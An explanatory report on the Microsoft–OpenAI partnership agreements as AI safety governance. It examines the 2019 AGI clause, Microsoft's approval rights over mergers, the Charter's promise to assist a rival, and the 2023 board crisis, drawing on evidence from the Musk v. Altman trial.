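# The Microsoft–OpenAI Partnership Agreement as an Instrument of AI Safety Governance

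## The two companies, their contracts and what is publicly known of them

OpenAI is the American company behind the GPT family of AI models and the chatbot ChatGPT. Microsoft was for years its largest investor and its only supplier of cloud computing, which is computing power rented from the supplier's data centres. A series of contracts has governed the relationship since 2019. Most of the terms concern money, computing and access to technology, but a few concerned AI safety. Under the best known of these, Microsoft's rights would end when OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work. The safety terms matter for AI governance because they were part of a contract with another firm, while many of AI developers' safety promises are in policies that the developers write and can change themselves.

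### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Its first announcement (OpenAI, 2015) described research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and listed donors, including Amazon Web Services, who had together pledged $1 billion. Before the founding, Altman had proposed a safety board, with himself and Musk as its first members, as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes the October 2015 email in which he made this proposal. A month later he suggested bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

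OpenAI published a fuller statement of its aims, the OpenAI Charter, in 2018. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and states that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty, the duty to act in another's interest, is to humanity. OpenAI also promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI issued the Charter alone, with no other signatories.

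Training large models was expensive, and in March 2019 OpenAI announced that it had created a new company, OpenAI LP, to raise the billions of dollars it would need for computing and staff (OpenAI, 2019). Under what it called a "capped-profit" design, investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of their stake, and any return above that went to the nonprofit. The multiple for first-round investors was 100, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to negotiate lower multiples with later investors.

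The nonprofit's board controlled this company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

The cap was a looser constraint than it sounds. In a July 2019 email, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She added that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft's real money would come from revenue at Azure, its cloud business. The cap did not apply to that revenue. GeekWire, a technology news site, found the email while reviewing more than 200 court documents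 before the trial described below.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalisation, which reorganised its ownership and turned the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company with a legal duty to advance a stated mission and to consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. The company is now called OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation. The profit caps were removed, and according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all owners hold the same ordinary kind of stock. At closing, the Foundation held 26 percent, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that the change followed nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and that OpenAI altered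 its plans as a result.

Accounts differ on who controls OpenAI Group now. OpenAI says the Foundation does, since it appoints every director of the Group and can replace any of them at any time. GeekWire described the Foundation as a minority shareholder in a company it had "once controlled". OpenAI has the stronger legal argument, because the power to appoint directors does not depend on the size of the Foundation's stake. In practice, the Foundation's check on the Group looks weaker, because nearly the same people sit on both boards. At closing, every Foundation director but one also took a seat on the Group's board, so the Foundation's directors would mostly be replacing themselves. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

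### What each side traded

Microsoft first dealt with OpenAI as a seller of computing. A deal in 2016 moved OpenAI's research from Amazon's cloud to Azure. In 2017 Microsoft turned down a much larger request because of the cost, and in early 2018 its executives openly doubted that OpenAI was worth more of their money. GeekWire's documents suggest that fear of Google changed their minds. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to chief executive Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he "got very, very worried" looking at how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models.

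In July 2019 the two companies announced an exchange that set the pattern for their later agreements. Microsoft invested $1 billion and agreed to develop new supercomputers with OpenAI. In return it received an IP licence, a contractual right to use OpenAI's intellectual property. In the later agreements this licence covers models, products and the methods behind them, but at the time OpenAI (2019) wrote only that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising them. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

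According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom, Altman testified in May 2026 that Microsoft may commercialise only what OpenAI commercialises itself or with other partners, so if OpenAI holds something back for safety reasons, Microsoft cannot commercialise it either. If that is right, the licence leaves OpenAI free to withhold a dangerous system from the market. But Altman was answering a friendly question from Microsoft's lawyer in a case where both companies were defendants.

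OpenAI agreed to use Azure as its only cloud provider, so part of Microsoft's cash might come back as cloud purchases, as Fortune pointed out. Microsoft in turn gained exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and Azure became the only outside cloud on which customers could reach OpenAI's models through an API, the interface that lets one company's software call on another's. The Azure requirement clearly constrained OpenAI, which signed a $38 billion computing deal with Amazon six days after the October 2025 agreement took effect.

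Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue, which press reports put at 20 percent. The companies' two latest announcements give no figure, and in April 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote only that payments would continue "at the same percentage". OpenAI owes this share on its sales whether or not it makes a profit, unlike an investor's return. Before the recapitalisation, Microsoft also had a claim on OpenAI's profits, roughly 49 percent of them according to The Decoder.

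Microsoft's investment was large enough to give it influence beyond the written terms, and the relationship pushed OpenAI to sell more and sooner, whatever the contracts provided on safety. Mira Murati, a vice president at OpenAI in 2022, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to reach a $100 million revenue target that year to keep Microsoft investing. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales team.

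Most of the dates and sums in the table below come from GeekWire's reporting. The last two rows come from the companies' own announcements, OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026).

| Date | Deal | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Azure agreement | Azure becomes OpenAI's primary cloud; Altman had negotiated $50 million of computing over three years |
| July 2019 | $1 billion investment | Exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence for Microsoft, with an option to invest a second billion |
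| March 2021 | Investment of up to $2 billion | Not public until January 2023 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion investment | Talks had begun in summer 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT |
| October 2025 | New agreement, alongside the recapitalisation | Licence to models and products through 2032; OpenAI to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services; an expert panel to verify any claim of AGI |
| April 2026 | Amendment | Licence becomes non-exclusive; revenue share continues through 2030, up to a total cap |

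The three investments from 2019 to 2023 come to about $13 billion. At the recapitalisation the companies valued Microsoft's holding at approximately $135 billion.

A safety commitment in a contract like these may bind a developer more firmly than the same words in a voluntary policy. The other party usually has a reason to notice a breach, can ask a court for damages or an order to perform, and must consent to any change. On 26 April 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which sets out five principles that do not repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing and assist. It needed nobody else's agreement to do so. The next day it announced an amendment to its contract with Microsoft, which required Microsoft's agreement. However, a counterparty will enforce a term when enforcement suits it, and if the term protects the public more than either signatory, the two may well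 agree to drop it.

### The evidence and its limits

OpenAI and Microsoft publish only summaries of their agreements. The October 2025 summary is about a page long. The April 2026 summary has five bullet points, one of which mentions a total cap on the revenue share without giving its size. The companies did not disclose the 2021 investment for nearly two years. A joint summary is good evidence that a term exists, because both companies have put their names to it. It is much weaker evidence of how the term works, because definitions, exceptions and procedures are the first details cut when a contract is summarized in a blog post.

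Reporters have filled some of the gaps. A figure known only from press reports, such as the 20 percent revenue share, is less reliable than one in a signed document. This is true even when several outlets repeat the figure, because they may all be relying on the same few people.

The richest source is the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in a federal court in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. The case put private emails, text messages, internal memos and sworn testimony on the public record, and in May 2026 the 2019 contract itself became public as a trial exhibit. Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accused Altman and Brockman of exploiting his early donations, about $38 million, to build a business that made them rich. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), he wanted up to $134 billion in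 damages for the nonprofit, the removal of both men and an order unwinding the 2025 conversion. He also accused Microsoft, a defendant in the case, of aiding and abetting the alleged wrong. All the defendants denied the allegations.

Litigants chose these documents to help them win. GeekWire called the batch it read a partial record that Musk's side had selected to support his claims. The public copy of a 2017 email about the cost of OpenAI's computing request also lacks the numbers, and a 2023 exchange about candidates for OpenAI's board lacks most of the names. A missing document or figure therefore proves very little. But the exhibits are often better evidence than the announcements, because the people writing in 2019 were mostly not writing for the public. Hood's remark about the profit cap, for example, would not have appeared in a press release. Testimony from 2026 requires more caution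 because many of the witnesses had money or reputation at stake in the outcome.

On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued after the statute of limitations expired, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, so the verdict does not show whether either company honoured the terms of the partnership. Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026).

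More of the contracts may become public. American securities rules generally require a company that sells shares to the public to describe its material contracts and file copies of them. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that OpenAI has started this process confidentially, so its filing is not yet public. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), the company has since delayed the share sale to the first half of 2027.

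## The 2019 clause that ended Microsoft's rights at AGI

The AGI clause limited Microsoft's licence to technology that OpenAI developed before it reached AGI. OpenAI alluded to this limit when it announced the investment in July 2019, but the contract itself stayed private until May 2026. It became public because *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) in *Musk v. Altman* required the lawyers to publish admitted exhibits each day.

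The contract is 36 pages long. A short note in The Verge, *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), quotes its definition of AGI. Most public accounts of the rest of the mechanism come from OpenAI's descriptions and press reports, so the definition is better documented than the procedure.

### A definition borrowed from the Charter

The contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI had used almost the same words in its Charter the year before, but with the plural "systems". A set of specialised programs, such as one for software and another for accounts, might together count as AGI under the Charter's wording. The contract seems to require a single system that does most of this work, which is harder to build. The change may just be a drafting habit, but Microsoft's lawyers could have used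 it in a dispute.

A contract that ends rights at AGI needs a definition precise enough for both sides to tell when AGI has arrived, whereas a charter can define the term loosely because it mainly sets out aims. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, pointed out that the Charter's definition is not concrete enough for this, and by 2023 the companies had reportedly added a profit threshold.

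Nearly every phrase in the definition is ambiguous. "Highly autonomous" has no stated minimum. "Outperforms humans" could refer to the average worker or the best specialist, and it ignores cost, so a system might qualify even if it cost far more than the people it outperformed. The definition also doesn't say how to measure "most" work. Suppose desk jobs account for 40 percent of the hours worked in an economy but 55 percent of the pay, and manual jobs account for the rest. A program that outperforms people at every desk job but can't do manual work would then outperform them at most valuable work as measured by pay, but not as measured by hours.

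The measure also changes with the economy. If software makes translation almost free, translation becomes a smaller share of the economy's valuable work. A system's skill at translation then counts for less towards the threshold, even though the system is as capable as before.

In his lawsuit, Musk was already alleging that OpenAI had reached the threshold of AGI. His complaint, reposted by HackerNoon, quoted Microsoft's own scientists, who had written that GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model in March 2023, could reasonably count as an early but incomplete version of AGI. This argument is weak under the contract's definition, because GPT-4 did not outperform people at most paid work and the scientists themselves called it incomplete. But they worked for the company that would lose its rights, so OpenAI could have quoted them against Microsoft in a dispute over a later, stronger model.

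### Who could declare AGI

The nonprofit board had the authority to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The Information reported that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030, and could lose that access early only if the board decided that the AI could outsmart humans.

OpenAI's July 2019 announcement said that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", but did not state that the contract excluded AGI or who would decide when AGI had arrived. Brockman told Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, that OpenAI would also refuse to license pre-AGI technology if doing so went against its mission. That safeguard is broader than the AGI clause because it would cover a dangerous system of any kind. However, it was only a statement of intent, and it depended on OpenAI staying free to choose what to license.

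By 2023 OpenAI was much more explicit on its web page about company structure. It wrote that the board determines when the company has attained AGI, and it repeated the definition in the singular. It added that AGI falls outside the IP licences and other commercial terms with Microsoft, which apply only to pre-AGI technology. "Other commercial terms" is broad and might include Microsoft's share of sales as well as its use of the models.

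OpenAI did not mention a test for the board to run, a notice period or a way for Microsoft to object in any of these descriptions. When the companies added an expert panel in October 2025, OpenAI wrote that the panel would "now" verify a declaration, which suggests that no outsider had this job before.

Microsoft could still have gone to court, where the result would have depended on how the clause was worded. If the contract treated AGI as whatever the board determined it to be, a judge would mostly have asked whether the board had acted honestly, because American courts generally expect a party with discretion under a contract to use it in good faith. If the contract defined AGI and left the board only to announce that it had been reached, a judge could have decided afresh whether the system met the definition, after hearing expert witnesses from each side. The case could easily have outlasted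 the disputed model's lead over its competitors, so a temporary order on who could use the model might have mattered more than the final judgment.

Only OpenAI had both the power and a reason to trigger the clause. Microsoft was unlikely to press for a declaration that would end its access to the best model in the world. Regulators, employees and the public were not parties to the contract, and outsiders can usually enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give them that right. OpenAI had no evident duty to test its models against the definition of AGI at any particular time. The clause was therefore closer to an option for OpenAI than a promise. This weakens the usual case for putting safety terms into contracts, because Microsoft, the other party, stood to benefit if OpenAI never triggered the clause.

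Microsoft might have influenced the decision through a seat on the nonprofit board, which Brockman told Kahn the company was entitled to but had not yet taken. A Microsoft director would probably have had to sit out the vote, since OpenAI reserved decisions of this kind for directors without a financial stake. But that director could have argued against a declaration beforehand and warned Microsoft that one was coming.

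### What Microsoft would have lost

Accounts differ on what a declaration of AGI would have done. Willison writes that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void, and The Information writes of OpenAI cutting off access. OpenAI's structure page described a narrower effect. If the licence covered only pre-AGI technology, Microsoft would have had no rights to the new system but kept its rights to earlier models. This narrower reading is more likely to be right because it fits the phrase "pre-AGI technologies", and because OpenAI, a party to the agreement, had no reason to understate its own power when it wrote the page. Microsoft might also have lost its exclusivity over the earlier models, since the companies' October 2025 summary describes the exclusive rights as lasting until AGI.

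On this reading, Microsoft would have kept a great deal. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes a trial exhibit from October 2020 in which Altman texted Musk that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of GPT-3, its most powerful language model at the time, for use in Microsoft's own products. A copy on Microsoft's servers would keep working after OpenAI had built something better. The last model before AGI might fall only slightly short of the definition, and Microsoft could have kept selling it. If the licence allowed changes to the model, Microsoft could also have tried to develop it into AGI itself.

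The same difficulty applies to methods. When developers build a new model, they usually reuse most of the data processing, training techniques and engineering behind the previous one. A company with full rights to everything developed up to the day before AGI would therefore know most of what it takes to build it. To keep AGI from Microsoft for long, the clause would have needed to cover the technology leading up to AGI as well as AGI itself.

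With Azure as its only cloud provider, OpenAI would have trained AGI in Microsoft's data centres and probably served it to customers from there. Ending Microsoft's licence would not have moved the model to another company's computers. In May 2023 Musk texted Altman that he was worried Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". OpenAI's dependence on Azure made this worry reasonable, even if the contract gave Microsoft no legal right to the system.

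The clause appears not to have affected Microsoft's investment, which was separate from its licence. As an investor, Microsoft was entitled to a capped share of OpenAI's profits, and profits from AGI would presumably have counted towards the cap. OpenAI would not tell Kahn how high Microsoft's cap was. OpenAI had considerable freedom over when to pay. In an August 2018 term sheet, a summary of the proposed terms for investors in the new company, it reserved the right to put all its cash flow back into research and warned that it might never make a profit. It may not have had as much freedom with Microsoft, which negotiated its own terms the following year.

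### The case for the clause as a safety device

OpenAI's founders were arguing about who would control AGI well before Microsoft invested. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led OpenAI's research, wrote to Musk that the structure under discussion could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI, so they wanted protection built into its structure.

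The AGI clause addressed the same worry about a corporation. A company with a licence to AGI could put it into its own products, under its own safety standards, and its shareholders would expect it to do so soon. If OpenAI then discovered a serious flaw, it would have to persuade a much larger firm to withdraw a profitable product. Without a licence, that firm could not deploy the system. The decision would rest with a board that owed its duties exclusively to the nonprofit, as OpenAI told prospective investors in the 2018 term sheet. OpenAI also advised them to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody knew what role money would play after AGI.

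The clause also closed a gap in the profit cap, which did not apply to Microsoft's revenue from Azure. With a licence to AGI, Microsoft could have made unlimited sums through Azure without reaching the cap. OpenAI told Kahn that AGI was certain to be worth many times the cap, so most of the value would go to humanity. That conclusion depended at least as much on the AGI clause as on the cap.

The timing helped OpenAI. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. OpenAI gave up little to get the term, even though it badly needed money and had little else to bargain with. An investor who expected AGI within a few years would have demanded far more in return, or refused. This is a good reason to write such terms early, while the event they cover still seems remote. The drawback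 is that a party that gives up something it thinks worthless has not really accepted the loss, and will want to reopen the deal once the value becomes clear.

### What the clause did not restrain

The clause restricted only Microsoft. After declaring AGI, OpenAI could have released it the same day, sold it to anyone or licensed it to one of Microsoft's competitors. OpenAI's descriptions of the clause include no requirement that the board find the system safe, test it or delay its release. The clause was no substitute for the bylaws Altman suggested in 2015, which would have restrained OpenAI by requiring board consent before a dangerous release.

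A defender can answer that the Charter and the nonprofit's control over the company were there to govern OpenAI's own conduct, and that the clause was only meant to keep Microsoft's licence from undercutting them. This is fair, but it means the clause was only as good as the board's judgement. It protected a careful board's decisions from Microsoft, but it would also have given a reckless or badly informed board sole command of the most powerful system in existence and removed a large, cautious company that might have objected.

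Altman's 2026 testimony raises a further doubt about how much the clause added. If Microsoft could commercialise only what OpenAI commercialised, as he told the court, then OpenAI could already keep a dangerous system off the market without declaring AGI, and the clause would have added little. It would still have mattered for Microsoft's internal use of a withheld system, and for systems that OpenAI chose to sell, though there it would mainly have affected who made the money. If Altman's account does not hold for the 2019 terms, the clause mattered more.

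A definition based on paid work is also a poor measure of danger. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, or break into the software that runs a power grid, but was useless at most jobs would be pre-AGI technology, and Microsoft's licence could cover it. A dependable system that did most office work but had no unusual capacity for harm might well qualify as AGI. A system that outperforms people at most work would presumably be good at biology and computer security too, but those dangerous skills could arrive years before the rest, and the clause made no provision for that period.

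The trial that made the contract public did not examine any of this. The Information reported that Gonzalez Rogers barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail, partly to spare the jury, and told them that the case was about an alleged breach of charitable trust. No court has considered whether the contract's central safety term would have made anyone safer.

### Whether the board would have declared honestly

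OpenAI would have gained commercially from declaring AGI, because it could then have stopped sharing its best system with Microsoft and sold it on whatever terms it liked. When one party can end the other's rights under a vague standard and benefit from doing so, it has an incentive to make a false declaration. Microsoft had the most obvious reason to fear such a declaration.

The usual reply is that the directors making the decision had nothing to gain, since those with a stake in the company could not vote on such questions. Altman told Musk in August 2018 that he planned to take no equity because he liked the idea of being "completely unconflicted". A director without shares would not profit from Microsoft losing its licence, and one who lied about AGI would have risked a lawsuit and a ruined reputation to make money for others.

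This answers the charge of personal greed, but directors can favour an organisation without owning any of it. The nonprofit itself had a large financial interest. Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, reported evidence that it had contributed assets to the for-profit company in exchange for a limited partner's interest and the "residual interest", the claim on whatever remained after investors received their capped returns. Ending Microsoft's rights could have made that residue much larger. A director could sincerely believe that more money for the nonprofit meant more benefit for humanity, and could read an ambiguous definition generously for that reason. Directors would also have relied on OpenAI's managers and researchers, many of whom held equity, for evidence about what the system could do.

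While OpenAI still needed Microsoft, it was mostly under pressure not to invoke the clause. In February 2021, during talks about a further investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and wanted to make it "a bunch of money as quickly as we can", according to emails that Gizmodo quoted. A company in that position would hesitate to tell its main source of cash and computing that the licence did not cover its newest model. Although the board was free to disagree with Altman, it could not easily have replaced Microsoft's money.

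A late declaration of AGI was a greater safety risk than an early one. If the board declared AGI too early, Microsoft would lose access to a system that was not yet AGI. That would be unfair to Microsoft's shareholders, but it would do little harm to the public unless OpenAI used its new freedom to sell the system more recklessly. If the board declared AGI too late, or never, Microsoft would have the technology that the clause was supposed to keep from it. Because the board held no shares, it had little motive to declare AGI falsely, but it still had a fairly strong institutional motive to delay a true declaration.

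Matt Levine, a finance columnist, imagined in 2023 what would happen if OpenAI's board did what the documents allowed. In the passage that Willison quotes, the board pays investors their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to running OpenAI for the benefit of humanity. Its AI solves all of humanity's problems, and nobody needs Microsoft's products any more. The investors wail, but they agreed to these terms and have "no legal recourse". Levine was joking about the happy ending, but his account of the investors' legal position was close to what OpenAI had told them in 2018. They had invested billions of dollars regardless. Some may have shared the mission, but The Information's reporting suggests that Microsoft, at least, did not expect anyone to use the terms.

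Investors may have a practical remedy even when they have no legal one. In November 2023 the board removed Altman as chief executive and Brockman as a director, for reasons unrelated to any AGI declaration. Lopatto and Field reported Brockman's testimony that he resigned shortly afterwards and began planning a new company with Altman, and that starting it inside Microsoft became an option after Nadella called him. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow them. Within days Altman was chief executive again, even though the board had the legal right to dismiss him.

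A board that declared AGI against Microsoft's wishes could have faced the same pressure. Microsoft could have offered jobs to the researchers who built the system, and it already had the computers and a licence to the earlier models. Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk in 2017 that the power to leave would matter little once AGI was close, but employees' threat to leave in 2023 was enough to reverse the board's decision.

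## Microsoft's power to block OpenAI's major decisions

The AGI clause restricted what Microsoft could take from OpenAI, but the 2019 deal also gave Microsoft approval rights as an investor, which let it block OpenAI's "Major Decisions," such as mergers. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, thought these rights broke a safety promise that OpenAI had made in its Charter a year earlier.

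### The promise to stop competing and assist

OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". A developer that is slightly behind can catch up by testing less, which may pressure the leader to test less too. Under the promise, OpenAI would leave the race and help any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

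Keeping the promise would have been expensive for OpenAI's investors, because OpenAI would have had to give up while it could still build AGI first. A rival with a 55 percent chance of building AGI within two years has a 45 percent chance of failing to, and OpenAI might then get there before it. The promise was also easy to avoid, because OpenAI did not say who would judge a rival's values or estimate its chances, and AI companies keep much of their progress secret.

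Even so, OpenAI kept presenting the promise as a real safeguard. Its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the promise, alongside the profit cap, as a way of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. Microsoft had reason to know about the Charter too, since its press release about its first investment mentioned it (Microsoft, 2019).

### Amodei's objection to the 2019 deal

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported Amodei's objection in a New Yorker profile of Altman in April 2026. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. Amodei had given Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to preserve the "merge-and-assist clause", the article's name for the Charter's promise, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was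 just betrayed," he recalled.

According to the article, Amodei confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and then made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he does not remember this. In 2020 Amodei, his sister Daniela and other colleagues left to found Anthropic, which is now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

The provision is well documented, because an internal OpenAI memo from the same month describes it. The confrontation is less certain, because Amodei runs a competitor and fell out with Altman years ago. But Fortune (2026) reported that Farrow and Marantz had obtained hundreds of pages of notes on Amodei's dealings with Altman at OpenAI. If Amodei wrote this episode down at the time, he did so before he had his own company to promote. Altman's reply is also weaker than a denial.

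### How the approval rights worked

GeekWire found the June 2019 memo among the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit. The investors in OpenAI LP were limited partners, who put in money and shared in the profits but did not run the business. Major Decisions required approval from a majority of them, with votes weighted by how much each had contributed. OpenAI needed this approval to merge with another company, dissolve itself, change its structure or pay money out to the partners.

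With its $1 billion, Microsoft had put in 85 percent of the money, which implies a total of about $1.18 billion, with roughly $180 million from other investors. Those investors together had only 15 percent of the votes, so they could not reach a majority without Microsoft. To get a decision through without Microsoft, OpenAI would have had to raise more than $820 million from other partners while Microsoft added nothing. Microsoft made the next large investment itself, in 2021.

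By the same arithmetic, Microsoft's approval was also enough to carry the partners' vote on a merger, even if the smaller investors objected. But the nonprofit board still controlled the company. Microsoft could only vote on mergers that OpenAI proposed, and its approval right did not let it dismiss a director.

Investors often ask for terms like these. An investor who supplies most of the money but has no control will want to stop the company from dissolving itself or merging on bad terms. Microsoft probably wanted the rights for this reason and gave little thought to the Charter, but the effect on OpenAI's promise would be the same whatever its motive.

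Nadella's trial testimony, as reported in Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9* (2026), suggests that Microsoft had a narrower power, the right to take part in major decisions that affected its commercial use of the technology. The memo is probably the better guide to the 2019 terms, because OpenAI wrote it at the time for its own use, while the testimony covered three investments over four years. However, the memo dates from the month before the companies announced the deal, so the final wording may differ.

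### Whether a veto over mergers defeats a promise to assist

Amodei's figure of 80 percent looks too high as a reading of the Charter. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to assist a rival but did not mention merging with one. OpenAI could have kept that promise by stopping training of its most advanced models, sharing its safety research or lending the rival some of its researchers, and GeekWire lists none of these steps among the Major Decisions. The Charter also contains commitments to share the benefits of AGI, do safety research and cooperate with other institutions, and a veto over mergers does not affect most of these.

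The veto matters more for the kind of help that a project two years from AGI would want. The most valuable help OpenAI could give would probably be to transfer the bulk of its researchers, models and computing power at once. That would be hard without a merger, a change of structure or a dissolution, and Microsoft could block all three.

A merger would also have made the promise easier to keep. If OpenAI stopped competing without one, its employees and investors would lose much of the value of their stakes, and many employees might have left for a competitor that was still developing AI. A merger could instead give them shares in the combined company. A merger that regulators had cleared would also carry less antitrust risk than an agreement between competitors not to compete, since American courts are hostile to such agreements.

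Other terms of the deal would have made assistance harder even without the veto. A January 2026 ruling in the Musk case, published as FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, lists some that neither side disputed. Microsoft's exclusive right to supply cloud computing bound the nonprofit as well as the company. Microsoft also received a one-year exclusive licence to commercialise one of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could not make that model open source during the year. The licence was a small obstacle at first, though Microsoft's rights grew in 2021 and 2023. The cloud term was a more serious obstacle because, if the leading project were at Google, OpenAI could not have moved its own work onto Google's computers without Microsoft's consent.

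OpenAI could have argued that Microsoft had no right to block a merger meant to fulfill the Charter, because every investor had agreed to put the Charter first. That argument would probably have failed. The Charter does not require a merger, and an investor who accepts that a company will put its mission first has not clearly promised to vote for a merger that serves that mission.

Microsoft could also have gone to court to protect its veto, whereas a rival laboratory waiting for OpenAI's help would have had no contract to sue on. OpenAI's promise to help still stood, but Microsoft had strong reasons to refuse and could veto the most useful way of keeping that promise.

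OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Drew, in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, reported Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about the idea. The talks soon collapsed over what Sutskever called "practical obstacles". Marketing AI Institute suggested that these probably involved the two companies' agreements with investors. Microsoft's veto would fit that explanation, but it is a guess. Helen Toner, a director at the time, disputed Sutskever's claim that she suggested the merger.

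In these talks, the directors were trying to end a leadership crisis, not to keep the Charter's promise to help a project on the verge of AGI. Still, Microsoft would have had good commercial reasons to say no, since Amazon and Google had both invested in Anthropic.

Farrow and Marantz suggest that the time to stop competing had arguably come by June 2025, when Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". This is doubtful, because the trigger depends on how close a particular rival is, not on how fast the field is moving. By April 2026, when OpenAI left the promise out of its new principles, Altman was arguing for nearly the opposite. Euronews (2026) quoted a blog post in which he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wrote that the solution was "for no one to have the ring". On that view, it would be a mistake for OpenAI to back a single leading project, with or without Microsoft's permission.

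### Microsoft's part in Altman's dismissal and return

As far as the memo's list shows, Microsoft's approval rights did not cover who ran OpenAI. Microsoft also had no seat on the nonprofit board, although Brockman had said in 2019 that it was entitled to one. The directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman on 17 November 2023 without consulting Microsoft. Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer and the board's choice as interim chief executive, phoned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news.

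The decision was at least partly about safety. According to Piedmont Exedra, the board relied in part on a report in which Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". At least one director had also heard of a reported lapse in safety review.

Microsoft had an alternative ready within about a day. On Saturday evening Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, whose team had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc., short for "responsible artificial intelligence". Smith wrote that Microsoft could fund it and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost roughly $25 billion, nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI. On Sunday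 night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

Hundreds of employees said they would leave, so the directors risked losing almost all of OpenAI's staff. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, voted five days later to bring him back, and testified that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. Microsoft's offer made that more likely because staff could leave without losing their pay, shares or colleagues.

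While Altman negotiated his return, he asked Microsoft's executives about candidates for a new board. On 21 November he asked whether one person would be acceptable, and Nadella replied "No". Scott's response to Diane Greene, a former chief executive of Google Cloud, was "strong strong no", according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. Nadella also opposed Bing Gordon, who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. Nadella testified that he objected to both because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. Those ties were a sensible concern for Microsoft's shareholders, but they had little to do with whether either candidate would make a good director of a nonprofit that owed its duty to humanity.

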